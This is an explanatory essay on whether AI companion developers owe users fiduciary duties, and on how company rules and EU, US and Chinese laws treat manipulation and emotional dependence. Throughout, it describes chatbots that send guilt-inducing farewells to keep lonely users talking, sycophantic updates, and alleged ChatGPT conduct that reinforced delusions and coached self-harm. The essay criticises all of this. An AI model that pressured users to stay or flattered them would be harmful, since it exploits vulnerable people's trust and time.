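A patient usually can't tell whether she needs the operation her doctor recommends. Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that without a fiduciary duty, an unscrupulous doctor could talk her into expensive treatment that does her no good. A shop may, within limits, promote whatever earns it the most, but a doctor has to recommend what is best for the patient and should tell her about any financial interest in the treatment. A trustee, who manages property for somebody else, has a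 similar duty and may not use the property to enrich herself.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending this idea to digital companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he calls a business an "information fiduciary" if its relationship with people gives it special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty regarding the information it gets from them. In 2018, more than a dozen US senators introduced a bill along these lines. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea was more useful as a model for legislation.

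Balkin's proposal is mainly about data, which is only part of Dennis's problem. The company could keep everything he tells it confidential and still train its chatbot to keep him talking late into the night.

### From control to an undertaking

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary duty to the way an AI system behaves. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers have continuing discretion over interests that are central to users' welfare, such as their mental health, time and attention.
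2. Users cannot protect themselves against the way developers use that discretion.
3. Users come to rely on developers more and more over time.
4. Through the system's design, developers undertake to act for users, who reasonably rely on this.

The first step applies to Dennis, whose sleep depends partly on the company's choices, but not to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month. Lange therefore limits the argument to extended use. Employers also have discretion over their workers' central interests without being their fiduciaries, so this step isn't enough by itself to establish a fiduciary duty.

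The second step is also sound. Dennis can change his settings, confide less or leave, but he can't inspect the training. Such vulnerability is a reason to protect users, but it doesn't show that developers owe them loyalty. A driver can't inspect how a factory made her brakes either. Safety standards and liability law protect her, and nobody expects the manufacturer to put her interests before its own.

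Reliance grows as users share more about themselves, build up a history with the system and become attached to it. Kirk and her colleagues' trial partly supports this, since people with warmer chatbots became more attached over a month. But people also come to rely on office software. Lange's second paper, *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), says that users are disappointed but not wronged when such a tool fails. A companion, unlike a spreadsheet, leads them to expect commitment.

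The argument depends on the fourth step. Some people are fiduciaries because of their legal position, such as trustees, and others because of how a relationship has developed. Lange puts developers in the second group. A system built for companionship expresses attentiveness, constancy and concern, which invites people to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger if the system is built for emotional support or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, and is meant for long-term use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can also qualify after months of personal use.

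Users' accounts give this step some support. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, found that companions told people "I'm here" and offered to listen and support them whenever they wanted to talk, which a user could reasonably take as an offer of help. But the study also describes companions that asked users to look after them, including one that constantly asked for reassurance that a participant loved it. Asking for care is different from undertaking to provide it, so the message that kept Dennis up is poor evidence of an undertaking. If the chatbot had offered him support on other nights, those offers would be better evidence, and the message would break them.

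A business can express warmth without promising to put its customers' interests before its profits. A hotel that calls its guests family hasn't made that promise, but its guests don't usually confide in it for months or depend on its judgement about their welfare. This is a difference of degree, yet Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing without saying exactly where it begins. Dennis's app is probably well past that point, though an assistant that someone uses mostly for invoices may not be.

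Lange's two papers are also hard to reconcile here. In the second, Lange holds that a user's trust is directed at the persona and not at the company behind it, but the fiduciary argument requires users to rely on the company. Dennis may never have thought about the company. The best reply is that people can rely on someone without having them in mind, as a hospital patient relies on a pharmacist she never meets. A court could ask what a reasonable user would take the design to convey, rather than whom Dennis was thinking of. On that approach, the company can have made an undertaking without meaning to.

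A company could avoid a fiduciary duty by designing a chatbot that openly presents itself as a commercial product and offers no support. Lonely people might still find it hard to leave, so fiduciary duties can't replace a rule on how all chatbots handle goodbyes.

### The four duties

If a developer is a fiduciary, Lange argues, it owes users four duties.

| Duty | What it requires | What it could mean for Dennis |
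|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Engagement targets must not shape the system at users' expense | The company may not choose a farewell because lonely users come back after it |
| Care | The developer must look for harm that builds up slowly, and respond to it | The company checks whether some users' sessions are running later and later into the night |
| Good faith | Changes must serve purposes consistent with the relationship | The company may not make his companion colder just to sell him a warmer version |
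| Candour | The system must not imply commitments the developer won't keep, and users must hear about important changes | The chatbot doesn't promise to be there forever, and the company warns him before altering its personality |

Other lists of duties are possible. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, courts have recognised different duties in different relationships, and Balkin's list includes confidentiality. Candour may also be hard to enforce. In the Hastings Law Journal, Dibadj finds that company directors' duty to disclose information to shareholders "remains painfully unclear" and that few cases address it.

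A developer's loyalty depends largely on what it measures. Lange sees no conflict in training a system on signals that track users' benefit. Satisfaction ratings track it imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, which falls under care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. By this standard, the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty, since OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, because they tie decisions about users to the developer's gain.

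A company's duty of care includes a duty to find out whether its system is harming users. Dennis can learn very little from losing forty minutes on one night, but the company can see two hundred nights. If it could detect a harmful pattern and doesn't look, Lange considers it in breach even if the harm was unavoidable. Fiduciary law usually requires only reasonable inquiry, and Lange wants outside reviewers to assess any claim that monitoring would cost too much. However, this duty requires the company to watch its users more closely, which gives it more power over them. The company may design its system to limit monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which was the real reason.

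### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest doesn't affect its judgement. If that is impossible too, it must stop the conflicted activity.

The program described earlier chose guilt-inducing farewells because they brought more users back. The company could eliminate that particular conflict by no longer using return visits to choose farewells. It could instead neutralise the conflict by giving the decision to a team whose pay and targets don't depend on visits, and having outsiders review the team's choices. If visits still influenced the result, the company would have to stop optimising farewells altogether.

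Lange thinks neutralising a conflict of interest is harder for AI developers than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but engagement can be part of the target a system is trained to reach. Separating the teams won't help much if the training data still rewards long conversations. Lange doesn't say exactly how much a developer would then have to give up. It seems reasonable to read "activity" narrowly, so that the company must stop the conflicted training but may keep selling a companion chatbot.

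### A breach without harm

Suppose a trustee invests a client's money in a business she partly owns, and the investment does well. The client is richer, but the trustee has still breached her duty of loyalty. Lange explains that the wrong lies in the basis of her decision, not its result. The client was entitled to a judgement that the trustee's own profit had not influenced.

This matters for chatbots because harm is hard to trace. Even when a chatbot's clinging farewell messages clearly keep more users online, nobody can tell which users would otherwise have left, so a user who had to prove harm would probably lose. A user alleging disloyalty would only have to show how the company chose those messages, which its internal records could establish.

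The rule may seem too strict, since every business wants to keep its customers. Lange replies that a loyal developer may still make a profit, as long as it doesn't put its own interests above its users'. But Lange also writes that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, which would make neutralising one pointless. It makes more sense to say that a developer breaches its duty when it acts on a conflict it hasn't neutralised. Even then, a breach that causes no harm might justify an order to change the training but little or no compensation.

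### When the terms of service disclaim the duty

A company's terms may say that it does not undertake to act in users' interests. Whether that clause removes a fiduciary duty depends partly on where such duties come from. Lange notes that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two law-and-economics scholars, view them as default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over the matter. Lange's argument relies on the rival view that fiduciary duties are not reducible to contract and go beyond what the parties actually agreed.

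A default applies only until the parties choose something else, so on Easterbrook and Fischel's view the clause could remove the duty, although Dennis could still object that he never read it. On the rival view, a clause he accepted on the first day can't cancel what the chatbot conveys to him every evening. Lange compares this to a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over months and then points to a disclaimer in the contract. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings despite the disclaimer, but a court might not extend this to a companion app.

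Consent still matters on the rival view. Erickson describes loyalty as a ban on putting oneself first without the other person's consent. If the company explained that a dating service pays it for recommendations, Dennis could agree to receive them. But he can't waive every conflict of interest in advance without knowing what any of them are.

A bargain that reflects the parties' actual power is a poor basis for these duties. As the earlier table showed, under a duty based on such a bargain, the company could press Dennis to stay.

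Scanlon's test gives a better result. Dennis could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company invite people to rely on its product for months and then cancel its responsibility with a clause that few of them read. The company has a weaker objection to a principle that forbids this, because it can avoid the duty by selling a product that doesn't invite such reliance. The duty then rests on an imagined agreement, as Easterbrook and Fischel suggest, but the agreement is between equals, and a user can't undo it by ticking a box. This seems right for consumer chatbots, because the company writes both the chatbot's character and the disclaimer, and it shouldn't be the one to decide which of them determines its responsibility.

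### When a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play in an update it had not disclosed, and some users grieved the loss. Users returned to companions they had talked to for months or years and described them as "cold" or "a different person". Lange cites research in which active users had rated their bond with the companion as closer than that with their closest human friend. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold. The reaction was clearly large, although posts aren't diagnoses and upset users are probably more likely to write them.

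Lange calls the company's position "unilateral relationship revision power". The company can change how the companion behaves, and users can't hold the company to account within the conversation. Lange illustrates this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, complaining to Christian about the words wouldn't reach Cyrano. If Dennis complains to his chatbot about its new manner, it may well apologise, but it didn't make the change and can't promise to reverse it. He can also complain to the company, but only as a customer.

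Doctors and lawyers mostly deal with vulnerability they didn't cause, whereas the maker of a companion chatbot helps create its users' dependence and keeps the power to change what they depend on. Lange concludes that duties of loyalty and care apply more strongly to the maker.

One objection is that a novelist also controls a character that readers love, and may kill the character off. Lange replies that a novel doesn't build expectations of commitment through months of conversation with the reader. Another objection is that users know they are talking to software. Lange answers that the product is designed to create these expectations anyway. This answer is only partly convincing, since adults who know that companies update their apps can hardly expect a companion never to change. They can reasonably expect some warning, though, and Lange doesn't ask for permanence either. A company may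 change or retire a companion, but it should not let the companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to keep that promise.

A developer that acts in good faith is harder to judge. Lange imagines one that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes users will be better off. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose engagement. Lange still finds a breach, because users never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. The same reasoning might apply to a company that replaces Dennis's clinging farewell with a plain one for his own good.

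The change probably doesn't breach good faith. Dennis was owed a chatbot that didn't exploit his loneliness, so the change ends a breach of loyalty and doesn't just impose the company's idea of a good life on him. Good faith also permits changes that the law requires or that protect children. This could matter in Replika's case, because Italy's data protection authority acted against the app's maker, Luka, in the same month, citing its lack of age checks among other things. But even a justified change calls for notice, and Ruth, who enjoys the pleading as fiction, could fairly ask for an alternative if the company acts on its own view of her welfare.

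### Appropriate relationships

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind or Google Research, starts with the relationship between the user and the AI assistant. It calls a relationship appropriate if it isn't inappropriate, which leaves people free to decide what kind of relationship they want, if any. Its test uses four values drawn from human relationships: benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care.

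Manzini and colleagues distinguish emotional dependence, where parting with the assistant is emotionally difficult, from material dependence, where parting with it causes practical difficulties. For example, a visually impaired woman might turn down a healthcare assistance programme because her AI assistant already helps her find her way around the city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, she has neither form of help. Manzini and colleagues argue that a developer should take steps to limit the harm when it discontinues a service. They do not apply doctors' fiduciary responsibilities directly to developers, but they think the moral reasons behind those responsibilities plausibly apply.

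Both accounts give reason to object to the message Dennis received. Manzini and colleagues say that developers should not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them suggest that they missed the user. The accounts differ when a company trains an assistant to retain users and nobody is worse off. Lange would call that disloyal, but Manzini and colleagues would have less to object to. Their approach has the advantage of also covering products that never offered anyone support, because it doesn't require an undertaking. Lange's lets Dennis make a more definite demand of a particular company.

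### Duties to shareholders

The best-known criticism of information fiduciaries comes from Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Company directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen doubt that Facebook, their example, could put users first without giving up behavioural advertising, since advertisers are its only paying customers. They also think the comparison with doctors is weak. A doctor needs a patient's private information to treat her, but Facebook doesn't need to track people to connect them with their friends.

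In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) replies that Khan and Pozen confuse companies with their directors. Balkin would impose duties on the company, while Delaware law, under which the relevant companies are incorporated, imposes duties on directors, so neither would owe two conflicting sets of duties. Courts also rarely second-guess directors who say that a decision serves shareholders in the long run. Tuch cites a commentator who regards *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan case from 1919, as the only one outside corporate takeovers in which a court enforced a duty to maximise profit. Most importantly, directors must ensure that the company obeys the law, even when breaking it would be profitable, and this would include any law requiring loyalty to users. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

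Tuch's answer to the legal objection is convincing, but directors who are allowed, or even required, to obey a rule can still be tempted to break it if they are unlikely to be caught. Tuch accepts that strict duties could force major changes in how digital companies do business, and suggests that these changes might be desirable.

Some of the criticism also applies less to companion apps than to Facebook. Dennis pays for the service himself, and the chatbot can't talk to him about his divorce unless he tells it something private. But the company still profits if he finds it hard to cancel, and he knows little about how the company trains the chatbot.

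Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label will make people complacent about the power of large platforms and less willing to regulate them. The risk is real, because a company could set up a review team, call itself a fiduciary and keep its retention targets unchanged. Lange acknowledges this and presents the duties as a supplement to regulation and competition policy, not a substitute.

### Who is left out

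Lange's argument is about services that a developer hosts and controls. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and if Dennis ran one on his own computer, no company could change his companion overnight. Lange leaves open whether fiduciary duties would then fall on the original developer, the person who runs the model, or nobody.

When several companies share control, Lange assigns each duty to whoever makes the relevant decisions. A firm that trains the underlying model owes loyalty when it chooses its training targets, and an app maker that monitors users and updates the persona owes care and good faith. This division is sensible, but the app maker may not know what the model was trained to maximise, and the firm that trained it may never see Dennis's conversations. Each could blame the other unless their contract obliges them to share what they know.

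Developers owe these duties to individual users, whose interests can conflict. Ruth wants a companion that begs her to stay, but Dennis is better off without one. Loyalty to each of them doesn't determine what the company's default should be, and Lange leaves such conflicts for later work. The argument also covers only people who choose to use a system, so it doesn't settle what a developer owes a worker whose employer requires her to use one.

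Dennis's sister is not a user, so the company owes her no fiduciary duty. The company's loyalty to Dennis might protect her indirectly if he would rather be talking to her. But if he is happy with his evenings, a company that served only his interests would have no reason to consider hers. Manzini and colleagues allow that a relationship that benefits a user can still be inappropriate if he neglects people who materially depend on him. Dennis's sister misses him but doesn't depend on him in that way. Under Scanlon's test, she can still object to the rule that keeps him talking.

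## Company rules and laws against manipulation and dependence

Lange's four duties are only a proposal, so Dennis can't enforce them in court. The rules that exist in December 2026 come from developers and legislatures. Many mention manipulation or emotional dependence, but hardly any would clearly stop a chatbot from telling a 54-year-old man that it will be hurt if he leaves.

### What OpenAI promises

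OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the document is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, the model should work out what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word, and not tell them what it thinks they want to hear.

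In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Under one new passage that applies directly to goodbyes, the model should consider how a user might respond after a chance to think. The passage gives the example of someone who would later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise such a point, but it may not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. By this standard, the model should simply say good night to Dennis, since he has decided to go to bed and nothing suggests that he would regret it in the morning.

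The Spec's "red-line principles" are commitments about how OpenAI will let people use its models, and Mowshowitz reports that the update left them unchanged. In the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, one principle rules out using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. A section called "No other objectives" also forbids the model from pursuing goals outside its instructions, such as raising revenue for OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI described that section as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

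That phrase is the nearest thing in the Spec to a ban on engagement optimisation, but the word "non-beneficial" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Dennis stayed for forty minutes, answered every message and may have enjoyed it. Someone at the company would have to decide that this time did him no good, and its records of his visits wouldn't show that.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, even with users who see the assistant as a companion. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, the highest in the Spec, so neither users nor the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override it.

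If the company behind Dennis's app rents its model from OpenAI, the rule on real-world ties would apply to his chatbot too. The rule on revenue would help him less, because the October 2025 text mentions the revenue of OpenAI and other providers of language models, but not that of an app maker who rents one. The app maker's instructions also take priority over the user's. If the app maker told the model to keep conversations going, the model could refuse only if it detected that this conflicted with a root-level rule.

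OpenAI's staff write the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI updated it at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Some changes came from public comments. The company has also asked where people disagree with the latest version, but it alone decides what to do with the answers.

Users cannot enforce the Spec. It creates no complaints body and no right to compensation, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect it. A clingy reply from ChatGPT might therefore be a fault that OpenAI intends to fix, but Dennis couldn't demand a fix by any particular date.

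*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against the Spec, using a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, and concedes that a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. The tests are useful, but OpenAI writes the rules, designs the tests and marks the results. Short scenarios also can't reproduce what a model writes to someone after seven months of conversation.

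Some of OpenAI's voluntary changes are improvements. In March 2026 it altered one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", including openings such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing resembles the curiosity tactic that kept people longest in experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues. OpenAI found the problem itself, and no law required it to make the change. A company that knowingly kept such phrasing would not have broken any promise its customers could enforce.

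OpenAI also decides how much notice people get before it withdraws a model. On 29 January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Four months later it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Lange's duty of candour would require notice, and these dates show that OpenAI accepts the practice, but people attached to a model can't insist on more notice than the company offers.

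### Anthropic's constitution and a companion company's rule

*Claude's constitution* sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from other people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models. It is separate from the constitution that a thousand Americans helped to write in 2023. Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in *Claude's constitution* with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action.

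Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. People return to such a person because the time does them good, not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while caring that the person has other support as well. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. Businesses that build on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

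A friend who cared about Dennis wouldn't make him feel guilty for going to bed, so the clinging farewell fails this standard. The standard also covers tactics that nobody has listed yet, and subtler ones such as the curiosity tactic, which a caring friend wouldn't use night after night to keep someone up. But outsiders will find a breach harder to prove, because two auditors who can agree on whether a reply asked Dennis to stay may well disagree about whether a caring friend would have written it.

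Anthropic can revise the document, and its users cannot enforce it, just as OpenAI's users cannot enforce the Model Spec. Anthropic has released the text for anyone to reuse, so the maker of a companion app could adopt it. Dennis would then have a better promise, but he still could not enforce it.

Companion-app companies have also made rules, mostly about age. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by 25 November. It was then facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The rule is specific, and outsiders can test it by trying to open a teenager's account. It doesn't protect adults, because it limits who can talk to the characters without changing how the characters behave.

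### The European ban, element by element

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that explicitly forbids manipulation by AI. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans several practices outright, including manipulative techniques (paragraph 1(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerabilities (paragraph 1(b)).

Suppose Dennis lives in an EU country. To show that his chatbot's message breaks paragraph 1(a), a regulator would have to establish every element in the table.

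| What the regulator must show | The message Dennis received |
|---|---|
| Somebody sold, supplied or used an AI system | Clearly met |
| The system used a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Arguable, since the message came out of training and nobody wrote it |
| The aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, if guilt over an injury that did not happen impaired his judgement |
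| The person took a decision that he would not otherwise have taken | Provable for users as a group, but hardly for Dennis alone |
| This caused significant harm to somebody, or was reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

The message is visible, so it isn't subliminal. Whether it is "purposefully" manipulative is harder to say when nobody at the company asked for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, the word has a broad meaning. A system that picks up manipulative techniques in training, for instance by exploiting the feedback that people give it, can still fall under the ban. A company that took proper steps to prevent this has a good defence. Dennis's company rewarded long sessions and didn't look at what produced them, so its defence would be weak.

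The message causes "material distortion" only if it appreciably impairs Dennis's ability to decide, and the company would say that he knew the time, knew he was tired and chose to stay. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A shop assistant who asks a customer to look at one more thing is a poor comparison for the company's farewell, though the company might make it. The assistant doesn't claim that she will suffer if the customer leaves, and she hasn't been the customer's confidant for seven months.

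The fourth element is easier to prove than it looks, because the paragraph covers distortion of the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". A regulator could therefore compare users who got the clinging reply with users who got a plain one. In the earlier example, about 200 of every 1,000 users stayed because of the message. The regulator wouldn't have to identify those users, which would be impossible.

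The case would probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. The preamble mentions in particular serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and it covers harm that builds up over time. Two hundred late nights could count if they made Dennis ill. But the regulator would need evidence that they did, and Kirk and her colleagues found no effect on average health after a month with a warm chatbot. Lost evenings and neglected friendships do not obviously qualify. Significant harm to other people also counts, but it would be hard to argue that his sister's missing phone calls meet that standard.

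The threshold is also poorly suited to harm that is small for each person but large in total. If a farewell made five million customers each lose ten hours of sleep a year, together they would lose 50 million hours, yet perhaps none of them would have suffered significant harm. Paragraph 1(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to add up the losses, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

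Paragraph 1(b) is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it has no requirement about purposeful techniques or informed decisions. It bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely. Loneliness is not listed. A lawyer could argue that a divorced man in a new town is in a "specific social situation", but the preamble's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The harm must also fall on "that person or another person", with no mention of a group, so there is less room to add up small losses across many people.

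Without the two thresholds, the ban might cover sad songs, charity appeals and many useful products, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But a ban narrow enough to justify such fines will miss a lot of ordinary pressure.

The fines are also smaller than they sound for the companies relevant here. The maximum is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. An app maker with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of at most €1.4 million. If its farewell message, which pressures users to stay, brought in €2 million a year, the company could profit even if it was certain to be caught, though a regulator could also order it to stop. Dennis could complain to the national authority, but the Act itself would not get him compensation.

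### Older consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Dennis might do better under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Like the AI Act, which borrowed much of its wording, the directive forbids traders to materially distort people's decisions, but it has no threshold of significant harm. Under the Commission's guidance, these decisions can include continuing to use a service, so staying online might be enough. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, the directive judges it by its effect on an average member of that group, which would help if lonely people counted as such a group. But the directive defines these groups by infirmity, age or credulity, and loneliness isn't obviously any of these.

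People harmed by unfair practices can claim compensation or, where appropriate, end the contract. But the directive was written with shops and advertisements in mind, and a national authority would have to be the first to argue that the way a chatbot says goodbye is an aggressive sales practice.

The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and similar problems in digital products. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The act is not law, so it currently gives Dennis no protection. Once the Commission has made a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and companies normally get time to comply after that.

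### Twelve American state laws

In the United States, the states have legislated before Congress. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

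| Subject | What the laws share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | They cover chatbots that hold continuing conversations | Most cover only human-like bots that sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation |
| Disclosure | All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI | Some want one notice and others want repeated ones. In Washington a bot may not tell any user that it is human |
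| Crises | All twelve require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation in repeated or severe cases |
| Minors | Ten add protections, generally including measures against manipulation and dependence | Connecticut bans offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harms. New York's first law and Rhode Island's add nothing |
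| Professional claims | Several stop bots from posing as mental health professionals | Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including lawyers and dietitians |

Requiring disclosure does little for Dennis, who has never believed he was talking to a person. New York's law requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and then at least every three hours, so his extra forty minutes would normally fit between two reminders. Disclosure would help more if the user were confused about what he was talking to.

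The crisis rules are more valuable. When Dennis writes that he sees no reason to wake up tomorrow, every one of these laws would require the company to have a way to notice this and refer him to help. Oregon also requires the company to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if he keeps expressing such thoughts. These laws therefore cover danger, which is half of the safety rule that passed Scanlon's test, but their common duties don't include the other half, which requires the chatbot to let an adult leave.

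In most of these laws, the provisions on engagement and emotional pressure apply to minors. They typically require companies to take "reasonable measures" against practices such as offering points and rewards for longer use, or sending messages that discourage a child from seeking help from adults. In most states, these duties apply only if the company knows or ought to know that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to try to estimate users' ages, which raises disputes about how to check them.

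California's law lets an injured person sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general brings the case, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day. A company that ignored New York's law for a year would risk about $5.5 million, which might deter a start-up but not a large developer. Dennis could sue under California's law only if the company had broken one of that law's requirements, which don't include an explicit ban on making users feel guilty at bedtime.

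### New York and California go further for children

New York's second law, S9051B, adds protections for minors that its first law lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits companion chatbots from using them with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with the child. The law also forbids flattery, sexually explicit material, and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour.

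A message saying that the chatbot will be hurt if the user leaves suggests that it has emotions. From January, a company that sends this message to a 17-year-old in New York will probably be breaking the law, but this law will not apply if the company sends it to Dennis.

There are decent reasons for drawing the line at 18. Children can't bind themselves by contract, and a legislature can protect them without telling adults what to enjoy. Ruth, who wants her fictional lover to plead with her, could continue her melodramas. But the line makes less sense if the rule exists because the message impairs judgement, since being 54 doesn't protect Dennis from that. A state could restrict less for adults than for children and still ban messages that make adults feel guilty for logging off.

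Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. It may be hard to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from forbidden behaviour. She has a point, especially about flattery. A chatbot that tells a child her essay has a good opening might be giving accurate feedback or flattering her, and a nervous company may prefer a chatbot that praises nothing. The ban on claiming emotions is easier to apply, because an auditor can identify such claims from the wording of a reply.

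New York's attorney general can sue over violations. The penalties may include damages, the destruction of data and the closure of the chatbot. Closure is a strong threat to a company, but it would also affect the children who are attached to the chatbot. Given how Replika's users reacted to a sudden change, a court may have to consider how to close a companion chatbot gradually.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks a model poses to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks, and submit to an independent audit of whether they comply. Most of the other rules here depend on somebody noticing a breach and complaining, which Dennis's case shows is unlikely. An audit can find a breach without a complaint, but auditors checking for risks to children have no reason to examine what the chatbot writes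 to a lonely man in his fifties.

Federal law could override all of this. Levy notes that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little to regulate it.

### A Chinese rule about leaving

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft dealt with goodbyes more directly than any of the laws above. It covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, and would bar providers from designing them to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The services would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

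The draft also required companion services to offer a convenient way out and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to leave. If a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service would have to stop promptly. The rule applied to adults as well as children. In the case of Dennis, who typed that he was going to bed, a regulator with a rule like this would only have to show that he asked to leave and that the service obstructed him, not that the reply was manipulative, distorted his judgement or caused significant harm.

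The draft was not binding, but it shows that a legislator can describe the behaviour without settling what manipulation is. It also shows that a good rule can fall short as a social contract, because the regulator invited comments but users in China cannot vote out the government that decides what to do with those comments. The draft would have required a human to take over conversations about suicide and the company to notify a guardian or emergency contact. That could save lives, but it would also give companies and officials more reason to monitor what people confide.

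### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Most enforcement so far has come through general law on deceptive selling and dangerous products. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users to plan violence. They also allege that it coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves.

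According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their allegations.

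Eight states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, which already covers adults. Only three of them, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, are among the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, and those three laws do not take effect until 2027. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits follow Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety, so the threat is serious. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with eight here, seven of them Republicans. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

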